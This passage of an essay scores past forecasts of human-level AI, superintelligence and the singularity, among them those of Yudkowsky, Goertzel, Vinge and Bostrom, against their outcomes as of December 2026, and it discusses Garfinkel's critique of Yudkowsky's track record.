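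The forecasting site Metaculus instead lists specific tests that one unified system must pass. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces the criteria, which include a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio. The system must also control a robot that can assemble a model car. The five-minute experiment of 2025 doesn't meet the Turing test requirement, and solving open problems in mathematics doesn't show that a system can control such a robot.

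In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was July 2032, and the middle half of the distribution ran from November 2027 to December 2041. By March 2026, when Longterm Wiki saved a copy of the page, the median had moved only two months, to September 2032, despite rapid progress on benchmarks.

The milestone in an AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI analysed, was even more demanding. It required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, apparently including physical tasks. Even so, half of the 421 respondents expected this by 2030. Most were early in their careers and many expected AI to be dangerous, so they are not a neutral sample.

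| Definition | Main requirement | Do current systems meet it? | Date attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and co-authors, from Johnson | General competence comparable to an individual person's | Yes, in their view | Already here |
| LEAP, from the Forecasting Research Institute | Top-tenth professional level on 90% of non-physical tasks in every such job, at up to five times human cost | No | Median 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
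| Metaculus | One system that passes a two-hour Turing test, assembles a model car and meets other criteria | Not shown | September 2032, as of March 2026 |
| AI Digest survey, from Epoch AI | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | No | By 2030, for half of respondents |

The AI Digest respondents set a stricter standard for AGI than LEAP did, but still expected AI to meet it about twenty years sooner. Different definitions therefore explain only part of the disagreement. The two groups also disagree about how quickly AI will improve.

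Some current forecasts don't define the event they predict. Jason Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?") that this year's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. The report's publishers grade their predictions each autumn, and counted two of last year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. "AGI 2027" will be much harder to grade, since Chen and his co-authors could mark it correct today and most of the LEAP panel probably could not.

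Whether AI has reached human level is therefore disputed in December 2026. Few people deny that current systems outperform most people at a wide range of intellectual tasks, and I know of no serious argument that they can do every job. People disagree about where between those two points a system becomes human-level. Legg gives even his "minimal AGI" only a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

### Superintelligence and the singularity

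Superintelligence has not arrived by Bostrom's definition, which requires AI to far outdo the best human brains in practically every field. AI's recent results in mathematics may well meet that standard, but its designs for evaluations are of no use to professional evaluators.

Even the people who expect superintelligence soonest describe it as still to come. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put the chance of "top-expert-dominating AI" before 2028 at 35% to 65%. The term means systems that are better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, calls superintelligence in 2027 a real possibility but warns against treating it as the expected outcome.

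The singularity is harder to judge because Vinge's definition depends on who or what drives technological progress, and AI already contributes to that. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks studying the AI company Anthropic, where it reviewed internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

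That estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Most of the evidence concerned tasks with clear answers, where AI is strongest.

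Faster research with AI's help is still short of what Vinge described. Lifland and colleagues would mark the change at the point when a company would rather have only its AI researchers than the best human researchers and no AI. They now expect that in 2027, while Mowshowitz puts the chance for that year somewhat below half. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

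As of December 2026, the singularity has not happened, though the self-improvement that forecasters expected to produce it may have started. If the singularity does happen, it may be hard to date. Mowshowitz points out that self-improvement has no single starting moment, and that people who talk about "timelines" may mean when AI gains a capability, when that capability affects the world, or when humans lose the power to change course.

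### Why uneven ability has no single arrival date

Even precise definitions of human-level AI can give very different dates for its arrival, because AI overtakes people at different tasks in different years.

People can agree completely about what AI can do in each year and still disagree about when it reaches human level. Suppose, using invented dates, that AI matches people at half of all tasks by 2026, at 90% by 2032 and at every task by 2045. Someone who defines human-level AI as matching people at most tasks would date it to about 2026. Someone who requires 90% would choose 2032, and someone who requires every task would choose 2045.

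The choice of definition can reverse the ranking of two forecasters. Early, the invented forecaster from the previous section, gave each year of the 2020s a 4% chance, and Late gave each 0.5%. If the definition puts arrival in 2026, Early gave the correct year eight times as much probability as Late. If it puts arrival in 2045, and Early had spread its last 10% evenly over the thirty years from 2030, then Early gave the correct year about 0.33% and Late gave it 1.33%, four times as much.

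This matters because AI is catching up with people at different tasks over a period already longer than a year or two. Its abilities are uneven even across similar fields, and the best system depends on the kind of work. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 points on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability, but scored 164 on the software index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 167.

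Scores also vary with test conditions. OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% for the same model with the organisation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward its own notes. Someone using this test to decide when AI reached a threshold could come to opposite conclusions about the same model, depending on which score they used.

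None of the early forecasters explained how to date the arrival of a machine that is far above people at some tasks and below them at others. Bostrom came closest, because his phrase "practically every field" at least rules out a machine that excels only at mathematics. But he didn't say how many fields a machine could fail in, or how to weigh them. A grader can check a system against Legg's 2011 list of abilities for a proto-AGI, but the list includes no rule for a system that has only some of them.

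A grader can apply each forecaster's own definition where it is clear enough and report two scores where it isn't. For example, Early leads Late by eight to one if human-level AI arrived in 2026, and trails by about four to one if it hasn't arrived.

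## Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute: superintelligence between 2005 and 2020

Between 1996 and 2002, Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute gave several dates for superhuman AI, all of which passed years ago. The earliest forecast named 2021. By 2002 Yudkowsky thought 2008 to 2015 more likely, so his revisions made his forecast less accurate. He changed it mainly because he had come to believe he could build the AI himself.

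### The dates in order

Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, told the Extropians list about a new web essay, *Staring Into the Singularity*, that urged readers to get to the singularity as fast as possible. In the essay's calculation, computing speed doubles every two years of work, and AIs as capable as people take over the work. The first doubling takes them two calendar years, but because they run on the computers they are improving, the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The intervals 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … add up to four years, at which point the speed would theoretically be infinite.

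Yudkowsky found the starting point by projecting the growth of computer speed until it matched an estimate of the brain's processing power, which gave 2021. AI Impacts' *List of Analyses of Time to Human-Level AI* records 2021 as the date of the singularity. Read literally, though, his projection implies that computers would match the brain in 2021 and the singularity would follow about four years later, in 2025. Yudkowsky added that he would like to bring it about sooner.

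By March 1999, Yudkowsky had a reason to build AI quickly, because he expected a war fought with nanotechnology before 2015, and possibly as early as 2003. He made this prediction in the message that den Otter quoted, where he gave 2020 for a seed AI and 2006 at the earliest for his own project. He put humanity's chance of survival at 30% or less. He also considered another route, in which a person uses nanotechnology to become the first superhuman mind, but thought it would take until about 2040. On these dates, the war would come at least five years before any superhuman intelligence that might prevent it, unless somebody built the AI early.

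Six months later, someone on the list asked where 2020 came from. Yudkowsky replied that AI researchers would need until then "if I'm not running things", and that he would like to finish by 2005.

That October he posted a timeline of how he hoped the project would go. In *>H: The next 100 months* (Yudkowsky, 1999), the Singularity Institute borrows the world's spare computing power for a day and starts its seed AI on 8 January 2008. The program begins rewriting itself at 9 a.m. An hour later it takes over a small nanotechnology lab in the institute's basement to produce an assembler, a machine that builds things atom by atom. The singularity arrives at 2 p.m., with "no time to panic". The timeline was a wish, written partly for fun, so it would be unfair to score it, but it shows how little time he thought might pass between a working seed AI and superintelligence.

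*The Plan to Singularity* followed in January 2000 and set a target of 2010, though Yudkowsky would have preferred 2005. He thought it equally possible that AI and nanotechnology would both develop more slowly, but he didn't want to count on having until 2020.

A year later Yudkowsky had moved his date to 2008, and he gave a correspondent four reasons. He had worked out how to build a seed AI himself on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. He had sharply reduced his estimate of the computing power it would need. Nanotechnology had advanced much faster than he expected, and cognitive science and commercial AI had also exceeded his expectations. Finally, he had changed the question. He used to ask how ludicrous it was to think he would ever collect a state pension, and now he asked how soon he had to do anything he wanted to do before the singularity. He was therefore giving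 the earliest plausible date instead of the latest, so part of the move to 2008 may not have been a change of belief.

In 2001, the Singularity Institute wrote that it expected its "final-stage AI" to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Ben Garfinkel, 2022) quotes the passage. The institute called this only a guess and said that it depended heavily on funding.

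In January 2002 Yudkowsky repeated the range of 2005 to 2020 on the Extropians list, with 2008 to 2015 as the more likely part. He later explained that 2008 to 2015 was his real guess, and that he had moved both ends outward until a singularity outside the range no longer seemed very likely. Psychologists call this method anchoring and adjustment, and people who use it tend to stop adjusting too soon.

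In 2002, Yudkowsky was answering someone who had already muddled his earlier forecasts. This person thought Yudkowsky had predicted a singularity for 2006, and had then given a range of 2008 to 2025 in January 2001. The 2006 date may be the "most optimistic" one from 1999. Yudkowsky had mentioned 2025 only to dismiss it.

### A small team and a self-improving program

The 2001 range rests on the argument that a mind needs much less computing power than the size of the brain suggests, so a small team with the right theory could write a seed AI that runs on affordable computers. The seed AI would then improve itself until it reached superintelligence.

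For the first step, Yudkowsky pointed out that the brain's components switch only about 200 times a second, so the brain has to perform a vast number of operations at once to do anything quickly. A spreadsheet would also need massive parallel power on a processor that slow, he wrote. A fast chip can do the same operations one after another, so he cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

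That judgement shifts the forecast by decades. If computing speed doubles every two years, as Yudkowsky had assumed in 1996, a thousandfold improvement takes about 20 years and a ten-thousandfold one about 27. Subtracting 20 years from the 2021 date he gave in 1996 gives 2001, so by his own numbers the hardware was ready and only the program was missing.

The second step was also new. In the original plan, Yudkowsky wrote that a true mind was "simply too complex to be developed by any one project" with realistic funding. He wanted volunteers to develop the core of the AI as open-source software, which anyone can read and improve. An AI industry would then grow around it, selling tools that made programs cheaper to write and debug. After co-founding the institute, he added a note saying that this might be unnecessary, because a better understanding of seed AI might allow a private team to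 build one with fewer resources. The plan's long sequence of technologies had shrunk to three stages. The institute published its range soon after he changed his mind, before anyone had tested the new theory by building something.

This second step failed. The institute never built a seed AI, on a cluster of ordinary computers or any other hardware. Its plans included a new programming language called Flare. According to the 2001 documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language realistically could. Yudkowsky also wrote long technical documents on how to design a mind. By 2005 he had a newer theory, which he thought a few brilliant people could turn into a working AI. Garfinkel, who had only skimmed some of this work, knew of no promising research that built on it.

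AI advanced by a different route, as developers trained large neural networks using enormous amounts of data and computing power. In 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about how advanced AI would arrive, he still expected a small group to find some deep insights and write an AI clever enough to reprogram itself, "a brain in a box in a basement". Hanson thought that computing power and "content", meaning roughly data, would matter more. Garfinkel judges that the following decade looked more like Hanson's view. But Hanson didn't foresee deep learning either, and he praised Cyc, a hand-built store of common-sense knowledge that Garfinkel calls a dead end.

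Yudkowsky argued in that debate that a person's genetic information fits in less than a gigabyte, which suggests that the design of a mind is fairly compact. Garfinkel replies that computing power could still be the main obstacle even if the design is short. A short program may need an enormous amount of training before it can do anything useful. This describes today's systems well, so the gigabyte argument could be sound without supporting a date of 2008.

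Yudkowsky was wrong about how soon a small team could, by thinking hard, find a design for a mind that runs on a cluster of cheap computers. Somebody may still find one. The third step, runaway self-improvement, went untested throughout the forecast period because nobody had a program that could start it. AI now appears to be speeding up AI research, but at companies with huge computing budgets and after decades of progress by other means.

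### Scoring the range

The forecast was wrong, as no AI had surpassed humans in general ability by the end of 2020, and superintelligence has still not arrived six years later. The institute was also forecasting its own AI specifically, so a superintelligence built by another organisation in 2019 would have matched only the timing of its forecast.

| Date of statement | What Yudkowsky or the institute named | Date given | Kind of statement | Outcome |
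|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Computers match the brain, leading to a singularity | 2021 | Calculation | No singularity by then |
| 1999 | Nanotechnology | By 2010 | Personal guess | Wrong |
| March 1999 | War fought with nanotechnology | Before 2015 | Most realistic estimate | Wrong |
| March 1999 | Seed AI surpasses humanity | 2020 | Most realistic estimate, without his project | Wrong |
| March 1999 | His own project succeeds | 2006 | Most optimistic estimate | Did not happen |
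| January 2000 | Singularity through seed AI | 2010 | Target | Missed |
| 2001 | The institute's AI surpasses humans | 2005 to 2020, probably 2008 or 2010 | Best guess | Wrong |
| January 2002 | Singularity | 2005 to 2020, more likely 2008 to 2015 | Best guess | Wrong |

The range's scoring penalty depends on how much probability Yudkowsky left for later years, which he never stated. If "not very likely" meant a 10% chance of a singularity after 2020, the forecast scores ln 0.10, or −2.30, at the end of 2020. A 5% chance gives −3.00 and a 15% chance gives −1.90. In each case, the score at the end of 2026 can't be better, and it is worse if he put any of that probability on 2021 to 2026.

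Yudkowsky's January 2001 message suggests that the score is much worse. The correspondent had joked that he wouldn't have to finish paying his mortgage. Yudkowsky warned him not to plan on that, but told him he could "go ahead and rely on" a singularity before 2025. If that meant a 1% chance of a later date, the score is −4.61 or lower. Someone who in 2001 gave even odds of a singularity by the end of 2026 would score −0.69, having given today's outcome at least fifty times the probability Yudkowsky did.

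The institute's condition about funding does not seem to excuse the forecast's failure. The institute never had anything like the hundred million dollars a year that Yudkowsky had wanted, but it offered the range as its best guess about what would happen, which should already have allowed for a funding shortfall. Yudkowsky had also given 2020 as the date if his project went nowhere.

Yudkowsky's least wrong dates for superintelligence were the ones that assumed a world without his project. The 1996 calculation and the 1999 estimate both put it at about 2020, and they have missed by five or six years so far. The dates for his own project have missed by sixteen years or more. He was much more optimistic about the work he planned to do himself than about the work he expected from other people, and he knew much less about how they would do it.

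### Nanotechnology by 2010

In the 1999 essay that Garfinkel quotes, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He meant machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, which the engineer Eric Drexler had described in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. A graph of the smallest things people could manipulate had once pointed to about 2035. Yudkowsky thought new instruments had made the graph obsolete, because researchers could already position single atoms and form chemical bonds with a probe. He believed Drexler's own estimate was about 2013.

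This is the clearest miss, because people can argue about whether today's AI is at human level but not about whether factories can assemble goods atom by atom. Future Timeline's *Atom-by-atom manufacturing takes a step forward* (2026) reports that Drexler's vision "remains far from reality" forty years after the book. The article covers a new method for placing carbon atoms very precisely, which is only one of the basic requirements. Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* describes similar recent experiments with scanning tunnelling microscopes and says that detailed proposals for repairing tissue molecule by molecule are still largely theoretical.

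The war that Yudkowsky expected before 2015 didn't happen either. The absence of a war is usually weak evidence of how likely it was, since even a war with a 50% chance of happening is avoided half the time. But luck alone doesn't explain the absence of this war, because the weapons for it didn't exist.

The error also affected his AI dates. Nanotechnology set the deadline in his plan, and its faster progress was one of his reasons for moving his AI date to 2008. The two forecasts therefore weren't independent, so counting them as separate failures somewhat overstates the evidence against him.

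### Goertzel's ten years

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher developing a general AI system called Novamente, attached a stronger condition to his dates. The ten years in the title of his 2006 talk, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", applied only if people really tried. In *Brain Modeling versus Computer Science Approaches to AGI*, Goertzel (2007) suggested 2020 as a date by which powerful AGI was quite possible, provided somebody made a concerted effort to fund it. He admitted he had picked the number partly because it "has a nice ring to it". He thought copying the brain would take until about 2040 because neuroscientists understood so little of its higher functions.

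He also thought Novamente might get there in five years "if we got enough funding and everything went right". He estimated that his team had written about 40% of the system. Three people were working on it full time, teaching a simulated character to play fetch and to remember that hidden objects still exist. His customers paid for narrower tools and did not want to fund the rest.

A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition isn't met. Anyone who accepts that nobody "really tried" between 2006 and 2016 therefore can't count Goertzel's ten-year forecast as a failure or give him credit for it.

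A grader could score Goertzel's forecast only if he had also said how likely a serious effort was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he gave a 10% chance of a serious effort and a 60% chance of success if it happened. Ignoring the small chance of success without one, his overall probability was 6%, and his log score for a failure would be ln 0.94, or −0.06. A listener who remembered only "ten years" and took it as a 60% chance would score −0.92 for the same outcome. Goertzel's title made that mistake easy. He seems to have made it himself at the 2009 Singularity Summit, where, according to The New Atlantis (2009), he said he had seven years left. If the ten years start only when people really try, he should still have had ten left after three years without a serious effort.

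Of the two conditions on the Novamente forecast, only the funding can be checked independently. The only way to judge whether "everything went right" is to see whether the project succeeded, so that condition makes the forecast impossible to disprove. The 2020 date is easier to test. By then companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI were spending heavily on research aimed at general AI. If that counts as a concerted effort, the condition was met and powerful AGI still didn't arrive on time, though Goertzel's "quite possible" commits him to very little. He could also object that the money went to neural networks and that nobody funded a design like his.

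### Garfinkel's critique and the replies

By 2022 Yudkowsky had stopped naming years for the arrival of AI, but he was publicly saying that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, worried that newcomers were adopting this view out of respect for Yudkowsky, and argued that Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk deserved no more weight than those of any other smart person who has thought about the subject for a long time.

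Garfinkel cited a series of forecasts that he considered dramatic and overconfident. He called two of them fairly clear-cut: Yudkowsky's prediction that nanotechnology would cause human extinction by about 2010, and the institute's hope of building a superhuman AI at around the same time. The others, including the basement scenario of 2008 and Yudkowsky's confidence in early arguments for AI risk that Garfinkel thought still had large gaps, were more open to dispute. Garfinkel saw a similarity between the nanotechnology forecast and Yudkowsky's later view of AI, because both times Yudkowsky was far more certain than other people that a new technology would soon cause a catastrophe.

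The January 2001 message is better evidence of overconfidence than the range Garfinkel chose. The institute labelled its range a guess, but Yudkowsky told the man with the mortgage that he could rely on a date. Still, these are a few connected forecasts by one person over about five years, and they show that he was overconfident about timing around 2000. Judging whether this was a lasting habit depends mostly on the later examples, which people still disagree about.

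Yudkowsky's defenders answer that he was very young, about twenty when he last revised the nanotechnology essay, and few people would want to be judged on what they believed at that age. Garfinkel accepts that the example may be unfair. He keeps it because Yudkowsky had already thought hard about the subject and because the belief was, as Garfinkel understands it, a substantial part of the reason for founding the institute.

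Yudkowsky has also disowned the forecasts. On his website he asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different person who also happens to be named 'Eliezer Yudkowsky'". The forecasts remain part of his record, but they are weaker evidence about his later judgement if he has learned from his mistakes. What he learned is disputed. Garfinkel found that Yudkowsky, in writing about his early mistakes, mostly explained why he had been slow to see that AI itself was dangerous and said little about why his dates were wrong.

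In a 2021 essay attacking forecasts based on computer hardware, Yudkowsky quoted his own estimates of 2020 for AI and 2015 for war, and remarked that almost nobody in 1999 attached probabilities to such things. He thought being so plainly wrong had helped him, because he noticed the error, whereas a vague forecast would have let him keep the same bad reasoning. He has a point about vagueness, but the idea of putting numbers on uncertain questions already existed by then. Hanson had proposed betting on scientific disputes as early as 1990.

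Garfinkel also concedes that his examples are "cherry-picked" and that a fuller review would make Yudkowsky look better. He thinks the selection is fair because many readers already hold Yudkowsky in very high regard, and because Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes. In the comments on *[Link-post] On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, the LessWrong copy of the essay, one reader asked why anyone would publish something they knew to be strongly misleading. A selected list of failures can refute the claim that someone is nearly always right, but it can't show how often he is wrong.

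In the discussion below the essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo made the broader objection that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground. He argued that most people who escape such criticism never made a big claim that could fail. Yudkowsky had helped to invent the arguments for taking AI risk seriously, and over the following decade many careful people moved towards his position. Ngo considered this better evidence than anything on Garfinkel's list. Garfinkel replied that being an unusually original thinker and giving reliable probabilities are separate skills, and that it matters a great deal whether the risk of everyone dying soon is 5% or 99%.

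Ngo thought the exact probabilities rarely change what people should do. If Yudkowsky says 90% and a reader treats it as 45%, many decisions about which research to fund would be the same. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that the gap can be far larger. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom from AI at about 99.99%. At that probability, preventing human extinction from engineered diseases matters in only one future out of 10,000, while on Shah's own estimate of under 50% it matters in more than half of them.

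Shah's example shows why errors close to certainty are so serious, and the same applies to dates. A reader who halves a 60% chance of a singularity by 2025 gets a reasonable forecast, but halving the confidence of "you can rely on it" gives a view that Yudkowsky didn't hold. Ngo agreed there was a good case for calling Yudkowsky overconfident. He was defending Yudkowsky's choice of which problems to worry about, and someone can accept that defence without trusting any of the dates.

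## Vinge's 2005 to 2030 and Bostrom's first third of the century

Yudkowsky's dates for superhuman AI have all passed, but the periods covered by two well-known forecasts from the 1990s have not ended. Vinge's range runs to the end of 2030, and Bostrom's "first third" of the century runs to 2033. Both men reasoned from the growth of computing power. Bostrom also broke his reasoning into steps, so readers can check each one separately.

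### Vinge's three deadlines

Vinge presented his forecast at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In the abstract of the original paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he wrote that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". In the main text he predicted that someone would actually create it in that time. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates to keep his own deadline from sliding forward: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030."

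Vinge's thirty years ended in March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 was much weaker than the systems of late 2026, and even those don't beat people at everything, so the thirty-year forecast in the main text was wrong. His 2005 to 2030 range ends more than seven years later and is still open. Vinge offered the range as a more specific statement of the same belief, which is a good reason to grade him on it, but it is also more generous to him.

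The version of the forecast in the abstract is hard to grade. If developers reach superhuman AI in 2029 by enlarging the kind of network they already had in 2023, someone could argue that the means existed on time.

Vinge's range also has a loophole. He said he would be surprised if the event came late, but read literally, that doesn't cover the possibility that it never comes. He took that possibility seriously. The transhumanist philosopher Max More, in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*, quotes a 1997 interview in which Vinge said that his estimates hadn't changed, but that he saw the singularity as "one of the more plausible scenarios" and not as a certainty. Ten years later he gave a talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007). Still, he had said in 1993 that he believed it would happen, so his forecast should count as wrong if 2031 begins without it.

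Vinge's interim score depends on what he meant by "surprised". If he meant a 5% chance before 2005 and 5% after 2030, with the other 90% spread evenly over the 26 years between, about 81% of his probability falls before the end of 2026. If the event hasn't happened by then, he scores −1.67. With 10% at each end, he scores −1.50. The chance that the event then happens between 2027 and 2030 is 73% under the first assumption and 55% under the second.

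### The routes he allowed

Vinge's event could come about through AI, networks, close links between people and machines, or biologically improved brains. He thought having several routes was a reason for confidence, since only one has to work. But he also wrote that all except the biological route depend on better computer hardware, and he later commented that the biological route does too, indirectly. If hardware had stalled, all four might have stalled.

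Computers have advanced furthest so far, though Vinge expected faster progress from enhancing human minds, because there "the hardest development problems have already been solved". He also thought the internet might bring on the singularity before anything else did. The internet did prove essential, but in a way he didn't describe, by supplying much of the text on which developers trained large language models.

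The routes that depend on enhancing people have produced less. Brain implants now let some paralysed people type or speak through a computer, which is close to a medical use that Vinge foresaw, but they haven't made anyone more intelligent. He also suggested letting human-computer teams enter chess tournaments, to see whether they could beat a person or a computer playing alone. Organisers held such tournaments, and for some years the teams had an edge. Chess programs are now so strong that a human partner adds almost nothing.

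Vinge's 1993 paper suggests that he would not have counted a scientist working with a 2026 model as a greater-than-human intelligence, though some people might argue that it is one. He thought that a person with a PhD and a good computer could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test, yet he still put the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence at least twelve years away.

### The signs he told people to watch for

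Vinge described what people should see if the singularity was approaching and what they should see if it wasn't. Few forecasters of the time did this, and it means his reasoning can be partly checked before 2030.

Vinge's main economic sign was automation of higher and higher-level jobs, until only a shrinking elite did truly productive work and lasting unemployment set in. The automation has started, since AI systems now do programming and mathematics that used to require years of training. It is too early to judge the unemployment prediction. In his 1998 replies to commentators, he said he meant persistent unemployment rather than jobs moving to new sectors, and telling the two apart can take years.

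He also expected ideas to spread faster and radical ones to become commonplace. When he began writing, an idea could take decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the delay seemed to him to be about eighteen months, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination as he got older. The idea of superhuman machines has become commonplace, but people can discuss something for decades without it ever happening.

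A levelling-off of hardware performance in the early 2000s would have counted against Vinge's forecast. He thought this might happen if engineers could not automate the increasingly complicated work of designing chips. Single processors stopped getting much faster in the middle of that decade, but engineers used more of them in parallel, and total computing power kept growing.

By 1998 Vinge was more worried about software. He imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why the singularity had never come, and had them cite a rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Under Murphy's Counterpoint, the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, so each tenfold increase in power brings the same small gain. Large systems would keep failing because of their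 complexity.

He proposed watching how people build very large systems to tell which future was coming. If they kept engineering predictable software, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to unpredictable methods resembling biology, the singularity was probably coming, and in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might be best described as animals.

This was Vinge's best prediction. Fourteen years later deep learning took off. Its neural networks are loosely modelled on brain cells, and their developers can't predict exactly what they will do. Vinge asked whether anyone would accept such unpredictability where lives were at stake, and guessed that people would. Driverless taxis now depend on neural networks. Murphy's Counterpoint may also be partly true, because the test scores of neural networks have often risen by a roughly constant amount for each tenfold increase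 in computing power. Progress continued partly because companies were willing to pay for the next tenfold increase.

The signs suggest that AI is on the path Vinge had in mind rather than in the dead end he feared, but they are much weaker evidence about dates. Automation, faster-spreading ideas and brain-like software would all look much the same in 2026 whether superhuman intelligence was coming in 2029 or 2045.

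### The schedule in 2010, and Hanson's objection

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) called the singularity "not at all a sure thing" but the most likely future that avoids catastrophe. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) repeated this judgement and told an AI conference that he still held to his schedule of 2005 to 2030. As evidence, he noted that the fastest computers had passed 10¹⁵ operations a second, in line with Moravec's hardware projections. He no longer listed biology as a separate route to the singularity, and had added "Digital Gaia", a world full of tiny networked sensors and processors. He died in March 2024, nearly seven years before the end of his range.

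The earliest date that wouldn't have surprised Vinge was 2005, so a normal-looking 2004 was consistent with his forecast. Some critics dismissed the forecast before then anyway. In a talk summarised by the Long Now Foundation (2004), the science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling said the idea was showing its age, since it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible.

Robin Hanson organised a more careful examination in 1998. He writes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment and 13 did. Vinge replied to them, and a two-week open discussion followed on the Extropians list.

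Hanson's own objection, in a post titled *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, was to the speed of the change Vinge predicted. He thought most people would accept that our descendants could build superhuman minds and a world we can hardly imagine if they had a billion years. Vinge expected the minds within decades and the new world within a few years after that. Vinge supported this with an analogy: evolution can test a change only by trying it in the real world, people can test it in their heads thousands of times faster, and machines will be able to run such simulations faster still.

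Hanson took this to mean that faster processors make progress faster, and he saw two problems. Progress had accelerated greatly over the past hundred thousand years even though human brains had not become faster, and computers had become enormously faster over the past century without increasing the rate of progress much.

Hanson's second point has held up well since 1998, because computers have again become vastly more powerful without a matching jump in economic growth. But Vinge expected the jump only once machines could do the thinking, and for most of those years they couldn't. METR's tentative finding that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is some of the first direct evidence on the dispute, and it covers only one company. The objection also has little bearing on Vinge's dates. As late as 2008, in an essay that Gizmodo quotes, he described an experiment that transforms the world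 within hours. He could be wrong about that speed and still be right that superhuman intelligence would arrive by 2030.

### Bostrom's four premises

Bostrom's paper relies on four claims, which have fared very differently.

| Premise | Bostrom's figure or date | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The brain's computing power | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second | Unsettled |
| Supercomputers match it | 2004–2008 for the low figure, 2015–2024 for the high one | True |
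| Neuroscience shows how to write the software | About 2012 | False |
| Superintelligence soon follows human-level AI | No date | Open |

Bostrom got the high figure for the brain by multiplying about 10¹¹ neurons by about 5,000 connections per neuron, about 100 signals per second per connection, and perhaps 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷. The low figure came from Moravec, who had calculated how much computing a robot needs to do the job of the human retina and scaled that up to the whole brain. Bostrom thought the true value couldn't be much above the high figure but could be far below it, because large groups of neurons often fire together just to make a signal detectable above the noise.

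Nobody has settled the question. Bostrom hoped for firm evidence from Blue Brain, a project launched in 2005 to simulate brain tissue in great detail. He noted that simulating a whole brain in that much detail would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, some 200 times his high figure. The project never simulated a whole human brain. Today's AI doesn't settle the question either, because its developers didn't build it by copying a brain.

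The hardware premise is the clear success. In December 1997 the fastest supercomputer performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Reaching 10¹⁴ from there takes about six doublings, and reaching 2.5 × 10¹⁷ takes about seventeen. If power doubles every twelve months, supercomputers reach the higher figure in 2015, and if it doubles every eighteen months, in 2024. They passed 10¹⁴ in 2005. The American machine Summit passed 10¹⁷ in 2018, and Japan's Fugaku passed 2.5 × 10¹⁷ in 2020. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000) used a longer doubling time of two years and predicted that supercomputers would reach 10¹⁷ before 2019, which was right with a few months to spare.

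This success is less impressive because the ranges were wide. Bostrom's window covered twenty years, since he allowed for a thousandfold difference in the brain's computing power and for two rates of growth. The forecast was still a real test, because he doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about 2012.

Bostrom's software premise failed. He thought programmers could succeed without understanding the whole brain, because experiments suggested that the cortex is a general-purpose learning device. When researchers redirected visual signals into the hearing area of newborn ferrets' brains, that area became sensitive to visual features. People blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. He concluded that the brain might run on as few as two or three learning rules, which scientists could discover and programmers could copy. He called his estimate of fifteen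 years "a wild guess".

In 2012 neuroscientists still couldn't supply those rules. Deep learning took off that year, but it used backpropagation, which Bostrom had ruled out for large networks. He was right about the general direction, though, in preferring machines that learn from experience to hand-built systems like Cyc.

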